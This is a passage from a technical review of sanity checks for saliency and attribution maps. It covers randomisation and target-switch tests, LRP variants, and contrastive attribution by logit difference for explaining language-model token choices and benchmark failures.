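Hedström and colleagues also propose comparing maps by entropy, meaning how evenly a map's scores spread over a range of values, instead of pixel by pixel. Their check calculates how much the entropy rises when the whole model is randomized. A noise map has about the same entropy both times, so it gets no credit. This check does not work for a target-switch test, because a correct map for "dog" need not have higher or lower entropy than a correct map for "cat".

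### Should a faithful map change completely?

Binder and colleagues also argue that a network with only its upper layers randomised still has much in common with the original, because its lower layers detect the same features. If those lower layers do not respond to a smooth patch of lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. On VGG-16, they kept the first 12 layers, randomised the rest with five different seeds, and found that lake, skin and grass stayed unimportant while the outlines of a fish and a hat stayed visible.

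Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit receives n_L strong activations and n_S weak ones, and every strong one is at least K times as large as any weak one. If the weights are random with an average of zero, and the strong group raises the unit's sum, the probability that the weak group raises it at least as much is no more than

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n_L / n_S)).

For K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. With nine times as many weak activations, it is about 9%. The theorem covers a single unit. Binder and colleagues use examples to support extending it to whole networks.

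In networks with skip connections, even the logits can stay similar when a layer is randomised. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. If that input supplies 4 of a logit's 5 points and randomising the layer changes the layer's own contribution from 1 to −0.5, the logit falls only to 3.5, and most of a correct map stays the same. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed clearly correlated with their old values, and the LRP map hardly changed.

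This last argument applies to tests that randomise one layer at a time. The cascading check randomises the output layer first, which immediately destroys the link between features and classes, so surviving logits cannot explain why LRP maps stay the same in this check.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the model's parameters. They conclude that researchers should use the check only to see whether randomising those parameters changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

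### Which objections apply to switching the target?

The noise argument applies fully. Target-switch tests use the same similarity formulas, so speckle can pass for class sensitivity.

Shared blank regions also make whole maps more similar. If the lower layers ignore a patch of sky, correct maps for every class leave it blank. The top-5% overlap test largely avoids this problem because it uses only the highest scores.

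A strongly activated feature often gets a large score for both "cat" and "dog", but with opposite signs. For example, stripes might add 2 points to the cat logit and subtract 1 from the dog logit. A test that uses absolute scores would treat these opposite effects as similar and so penalise a correct map.

The argument from unchanged logits does not apply when the two classes' scores depend on different features. Randomising a layer may leave the cat's logit almost unchanged, but switching the target replaces it with a different logit. This holds even with skip connections, because what they copy also passes through each class's own weights in the last layer. It also holds when the logits have similar values. In the two-patch network, the logits are 5 and 4, but the correct maps are still (7, −2) for "cat" and (−1, 5) for "dog". The maps should be alike only to the extent that the classes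 share evidence.

The occlusion results do not show that LRP distinguishes between classes either, because guided backpropagation, which barely does, also did well.

### Does the reply answer the rank-1 collapse?

Binder and colleagues cite Sixt and colleagues' recommendation to discard methods that fail the check, but do not address the rank-1 theorem. Noise can explain why gradient maps score well, but not why z+ maps for unrelated classes have an SSIM close to 1.

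Preserved activations are not a sufficient explanation either. In the random-vector test by Sixt and colleagues, the z+ rule and LRP-0 used the same trained weights and activations. The vectors aligned only under the z+ rule, so the alignment must come from the rule.

The reply is stronger for composite LRP. In the VGG-16 example, Binder and colleagues used LRP-0 in the dense layers and the gamma rule, with γ between 1 and 0.01, in the convolutional layers. These settings keep more class information than the z+ rule, and some of the similarity in such maps may well be correct.

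### Passing the test with an empty map

In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compute a map for every class and compare the scores at each pixel. A pixel keeps a positive score for the target class only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. Otherwise its score becomes zero. With this change, gradient times input passes the randomisation check on VGG-19. When applied to LRP on VGG-16, the same change removes much of the bird that had stayed visible in the randomised network's map.

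In a randomised network with k classes, each class is equally likely to be the one that keeps its score at a pixel, so a given class's score there becomes zero with probability 1 − 1/k. With 1,000 classes, 99.9% of a class's map is blank. The check counts this as a large change even if the original map was meaningless.

Competition would also guarantee a pass in many target-switch tests. Except in ties, only one class can keep a positive score at each pixel, so the positive maps for two classes would never overlap, even if the scores were random. Competition can also delete real evidence. If fur adds 4 points to "cat" and 4.01 to "dog", it disappears from the "cat" map, even if it is the strongest evidence for "cat".

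*Playing the network backward* has a related problem, since it assigns a similarity of 0 when a map is constant over the whole image. LIME and KernelSHAP therefore get the best possible score on the fully randomised ResNet-50. Their maps are correct there, because hiding parts of the image no longer affects the output, but the score doesn't measure how well their maps explain the trained network.

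### Tasks with a known answer

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the randomisation check is misleading when each photograph shows a single object. A random network can respond to the object because nothing else is in the picture, and the correct map of the trained network marks the same object. They therefore joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, one from each of two groups of five classes, and trained ResNet-18 to name only the picture from the first group. For an espresso beside a baboon, the correct map marks the espresso.

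Guided backpropagation passed Yona and Greenfeld's test. In the examples they show, it marked the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one. This is consistent with the finding that it ignores the target class. Training changes the features in every layer, so a map can depend on training without depending on the class the user selects. Yona and Greenfeld made maps only for the true label, so they did not test whether the maps change with the selected class.

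Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used 21 logic datasets instead of pictures. Each dataset consists of short rows of numbers, and a formula of AND, OR and XOR gates determines each row's label. Some inputs never affect the label. If the formula is "A and B", both inputs must be true for a true label, but one false input is enough for a false label. The researchers know which inputs are sufficient for each row's label. They based their main results on networks that classified every possible row correctly.

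The study compared 14 attribution methods on small convolutional networks and transformers. The table gives two measures, and lower is better for both. The first is the percentage of rows in which a necessary input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant one, averaged over the two labels. For the second, the researchers hid the low-scoring inputs and trained a new network on the rest. If this network gave different labels to rows with the same relevant inputs, it must have inferred the labels from the irrelevant ones.

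| Method | Necessary input scored too low | Label readable from irrelevant inputs | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-Full | 46.0% | 31.1% | 9 |
| LRP-Rollout | 34.8% | 14.9% | 1 (tied) |
| LRP-Transformer | 35.9% | 23.7% | 7 |
| LRP-Transformer CLS | 53.0% | 17.7% | 14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 26.4% | 11.2% | 1 (tied) |
| DeepLIFT | 32.2% | 11.0% | 4 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.2% | 6.4% | 8 |
| Grad-CAM | 46.5% | 22.0% | 12 |

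No method reliably marked all the necessary inputs. Of the 14 methods, LRP-Full, the classic version, had the highest figure in the second column. LRP-Rollout ranked best of the four variants with LRP in their names, but Schwenke and Atzmueller describe it as a way of combining attention matrices, so its rank is weak evidence for relevance propagation.

The second column shows how a map can contain information about the class without explaining it. A computer can work out the label by checking which irrelevant inputs received low scores, but a person who looks at the highest scores would draw the wrong conclusion. A test that only measures whether maps differ between classes would give such a map a good score.

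The study compares rows with different labels, not two targets for one row, and it does not test the z+ rule against LRP-0. LRP-Full was tested on both kinds of network and the other three variants were tested only on transformers, so their averages are not strictly comparable. Some attributions counted as errors may correctly describe the networks, because a network that labels every row correctly can still let an irrelevant input shift its output slightly.

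### Controls for a class test

A sound target-switch test needs a random noise map, generated separately for each class, to show how much two maps differ when they contain no information. It also needs an edge map, which is the same for every class, to show how well an outline of the objects scores on localisation or faithfulness. Repeating the test for the same class on a slightly noisy copy of the image shows how much of the difference between two classes comes from instability. The test should keep the signs of the scores and report blank maps separately.

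The test should include pairs of similar classes and pairs of unrelated ones. If a method gives the same map for two breeds of cat, the model may be using the same evidence for both. If the method also gives that map for "minibus", shared evidence is a much less likely explanation. A noise map changes as much between similar classes as between unrelated ones.

Finally, the test has to measure faithfulness for both targets. One way is to remove the top region of the cat's map and record how far the cat's lead over the dog falls, then do the same with the dog's map and the dog's lead over the cat, and add the two drops. In the network with two patches, removing the flank changes the cat and dog logits from 5 and 4 to 0 and 4, so the cat's lead falls by 5. Removing the head changes them to 6 and 0, so the dog's lead also falls by 5, and a correct pair of maps scores 10.

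| Maps for the two classes | Difference between maps | Combined fall in the leads |
|---|---|---|
| Flank for cat, head for dog | Large | 10 |
| Flank for both, as a class-blind map might give | None | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| A patch picked at random for each class | Large in half of cases | 0 on average |
| Head for cat, flank for dog | Large | −10 |

The combined fall distinguishes the first row from the last, but the difference between the maps does not. A class-blind map always has a combined fall of 0, because removing the same region raises one class's lead by exactly as much as it lowers the other's. The combined fall suits maps meant to show what favours one class over the other. For maps meant to show everything that supports a class, the fall in that class's own logit is the better measure.

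Removing regions produces unnatural images, so the test works best on networks trained partly on images with missing parts, like those in the benchmark with artificial birds.

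## How is the question put to language models?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so it acts as a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. An attribution method can therefore score each token of the text so far to explain why the model generated one token instead of another.

### Why "barking" and not "crying"?

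*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) adapts three attribution methods to this kind of comparison. One of its examples is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". The table splits the logits of three candidates among the words of the prompt, using invented numbers.

| Word | Barking | Crying | Walking | Barking minus crying | Barking minus walking |
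|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| dog | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| from | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 11 | 8.5 | 9 | 2.5 | 2 |

"From" supplies more than half of the logit for "barking" because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". It does the same for "crying" and "walking", so it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over either. "Dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours it over "walking" because people usually want to stop something unpleasant. Yin and Neubig's contrastive maps highlighted the same two words, while ordinary maps usually gave the highest score to the token just before the prediction.

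Shared evidence is large in language models because the grammar, topic and tone of a text each raise the logits of many tokens together. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary removes little of this evidence. For example, if the word "from" adds 6 points to the logits of one token in fifty and nothing to the rest, the average is 0.12, so "from" is still credited with 5.88 points for each token it raises. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which traces logits back through a transformer, subtracts this average when it explains a single token and subtracts the rival token's logit when it compares two.

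### Subtracting before the backward pass

The last layer of a transformer produces a vector h, and the logit of token t is h · w_t, where w_t contains that token's output weights. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, start LRP from the logit difference

Δℓ = h · (w_t − w_c),

where t is the token the model wrote and c is the contrast token. They then pass this difference back to the prompt with the rules of AttnLRP, the version of LRP for transformers. In the example, this is equivalent to starting with a relevance of 11 at "barking", −8.5 at "crying" and 0 at every other token.

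Contrastive methods for image classifiers make the same kind of subtraction, often after computing two separate maps. As with contrastive excitation backprop, subtracting before or after the backward pass gives the same result if the pass is linear. AttnLRP's rules are all linear because they multiply the incoming relevance only by numbers that are the same for both tokens, so one backward pass from Δℓ gives the same map as two passes followed by a subtraction. Equal contributions also cancel because both logits keep their true sizes, whereas contrastive LRP for images gives the two maps equal totals.

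The order of subtraction matters if a method takes absolute values. Suppose the gradient at one input word is (3, −1) for "barking" and (−1, 3) for "crying". Adding up the absolute values first gives 4 for both tokens, so the difference is 0. Subtracting the gradients first, as Yin and Neubig do, gives (4, −4) and a score of 8.

Under the z+ rule, the result also depends on whether the developer merges the two output units into one with weights w_t − w_c. In the cat and dog network, the merged unit gives fur 0, stripes 1 and muzzle 0, while separate units give 0.13, 1.67 and −0.8. Merging makes no difference under LRP-0, and almost none under the epsilon rule if ε is tiny. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, uses the epsilon rule for the linear layers of language models, so it also avoids the long chains of z+ layers that make the maps for different classes similar.

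*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that a program can compute AttnLRP as a modified form of gradient times input. When the network multiplies two activations, the program treats half of the product as a constant. The output stays the same, but the gradient halves, so each factor receives half of the relevance. This version ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

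### Does the logit difference give better explanations?

Achtibat and colleagues first tested AttnLRP on language models by explaining single logits. On LLaMa 2-7b, they ran the same removal test as on vision transformers, with tokens instead of patches. On next-word prediction for Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93, compared with 7.85 for CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants, and 0.18 for gradient times input. In a question-answering test on Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP's highest-scoring token lay in the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. Neither test compares the maps for two candidate tokens.

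Yin and Neubig compared contrastive and ordinary maps on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". In each pair, a grammatical rule identifies the word that decides between the two, here "Katherine". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the deciding word generally ranked higher in contrastive maps than in ordinary ones, and ordinary maps did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. This test suits contrastive maps because it counts only the evidence that separates the two words.

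Ten graduate students also guessed which of two tokens GPT-2 had ranked higher. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. With maps made by erasing one token at a time, they were right 63.1% of the time with the ordinary version and 64.6% with the contrastive one. The gains are statistically significant but small, and the question was comparative, which again favours the contrastive maps.

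Later studies have mostly adopted the logit difference without testing it against a single logit. Arras and colleagues used it for every method in their comparison, which covered about 29,000 sentences. The models had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and a good map should highlight the verb's subject. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

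| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

A noisy method still performs poorly with a contrastive target. Gradient times input explains the same logit difference as AttnLRP, but it does slightly worse than random scores on GPT-2 small. ALTI-Logit, which splits the logit among the outputs of the transformer's layers, does best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP does best on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method differs between the models.

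The closest recent comparison comes from text classifiers, which choose among a few labels. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares two labels by keeping only the part of a text's internal representation that separates them. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) contrasts the text's activations with those of reference texts. Its maps were most faithful when the references came from other classes, less faithful when they were random, and least faithful when they came from the same class. This supports removing shared signals, but *Contrast-CAT* compares two texts, whereas the logit difference compares two outputs for one text.

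### Explaining failures on real benchmarks

Tan and colleagues tested whether the logit difference can explain mistakes on four widely used benchmarks. They first looked for the earliest token at which the answer went wrong. Four large language models each proposed a token, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed.

Replacing the wrong token with the contrast token had to repair the answer. The researchers took the highest-ranked suitable token from the model's top ten. If there was none, they looked at the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and then chose a token by hand. They also required the wrong token's logit to be more than 1 point higher than the contrast token's, which made the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. They call failures that met all these conditions "clean cases".

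| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Clean cases | No contrast token found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for AI agents | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

The method therefore did not apply to most of the failures. The rest are probably easier to explain than average, because changing a single token repaired them. The models are also very small by current standards.

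For each clean case, two annotators judged whether the AttnLRP map showed why the model had chosen the wrong token. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, it did in most cases. A more detailed analysis of 57 failures, excluding GAIA2, lists 23 that the map alone did not explain, so it explained the other 34 (60%). This share is uncertain because the paper describes these 57 as all the clean cases on the three benchmarks, while the percentages in the table imply about 145.

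In one IFEval case, the user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the rule. Words that favour "and" over the comma should have negative scores, but "commas" in the user's instruction did not. In the larger Qwen3-4B, that word had a clearly negative score. Giving too little weight to a relevant token was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. The opposite error, giving too much weight to an irrelevant token, was especially common on EvalPlus and GAIA2.

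When the map was unclear, Tan and colleagues built an attribution graph, which traces relevance between token positions from layer to layer. In one case, the model should have written an opening double angle bracket but wrote "First". In the graph, relevance from the earlier brackets rose sharply at layer 16, but "First" overtook them in later layers.

The graph left many of the MATH failures unexplained. In one, when calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, the model wrote 0 instead of 1 after 1.4. The prompt contains the right numbers, so the error lies in the calculation. A map can show that the model used those numbers without showing how it combined them. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such cases may require tracing individual neurons.

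Human annotators reached these verdicts by judging whether the attribution explained each failure. They initially agreed on 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%.

A masking test gives more objective evidence. In 60 failures, the researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient. The two LRP methods succeeded in every case. But the model did not have to switch to the correct token, and masking random tokens might sometimes have worked too. The test also left out AttnLRP maps of the wrong token's logit alone, so it does not show whether the contrast helped.

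Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on the same IFEval failures. The larger models usually preferred the correct token, and their relevance scores were more negative. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because LRP scores add up roughly to the logit difference, which becomes negative when the model prefers the correct token. The scores of the instruction itself became clearly negative, which is more informative than the overall shift.

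### A different contrast token can change the answer

In the example with the dog, the most important word is "dog" when the contrast token is "crying", and "stop" when it is "walking". Yin and Neubig compared common target words with 10,000 alternatives and grouped the alternatives that gave similar maps. For the target "he", one group consisted of female pronouns. For "black", one group contained other colours and another contained words such as "Asian" and "Italian". The choice of contrast token therefore determines which decision the map explains, such as the gender of a pronoun or the meaning of an adjective.

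Tan and colleagues found less variation. They tried three other plausible contrast tokens for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same. But positive scores mark support for the wrong token, which was the same in every comparison. The check leaves out negative scores, which mark support for the contrast token and are likely to change more when that token changes. In the case with the banned comma, the key word "commas" should have had a negative score.

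### When the error is longer than one token

Some errors build up over several steps of reasoning, and no single token marks where the answer goes wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest that future work compare whole phrases or steps.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) explains a longer passage, up to the model's entire response. It scores the passage by the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, each given the ones before it, and measures how this score changes when selected words of the prompt are masked. It then divides the change among those words, with positive and negative contributions that add up to the total. The method can explain errors spread over many tokens, but it compares two versions of the prompt rather than two possible answers.

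### Components that suppress a rival

A model can also favour a token by lowering a competing token's logit. Suppose a model has to choose between "Mary" and "John", whose logits are 5 and 7. If one component lowers John's logit to 4, Mary's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.73. Attributing Mary's logit alone gives this component no credit, because that logit is still 5, whereas attributing the difference between the two logits gives it a credit of 3.

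Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, acknowledge this problem in their own method. The method starts with the target token's output weights and sends them back through the transformer, with the activations held fixed. At each layer, this gives a vector pointing in the direction that would raise the target's logit. A component's score is its output multiplied by that vector.

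Jantsch and colleagues write that attribution that stops at the logit misses mechanisms that suppress tokens, such as the "negative name mover heads" that other researchers found in GPT-2, which are attention heads that lower the logits of names. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, restoring a tiny fraction of the components raised the correct name's probability to more than 140% of its normal value. The probability fell again as opposing components were restored.

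The logit difference accounts for only one rival, the chosen contrast token, so comparing "Mary" with "John" misses a component's suppression of "Peter". Explaining the probability would include every rival, but the softmax rule passes back almost no relevance when the model is nearly certain. Achtibat and colleagues suggest first dividing all the logits by a constant to soften the probabilities. Another possible target is the log-odds, which avoid this problem in image classifiers.

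In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained a mask that ranks a model's components by how much they matter for keeping its original answer. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests such rankings, their method significantly outperformed every other method they tested, including AttnLRP with the logit difference as its target. The benchmark's main score is also based on the logit difference, which has no upper limit, so very high values for some sets of components can hide poor results for others. Arora and colleagues therefore also measured how often the right token outranked its rival, and their method did well on that measure too.
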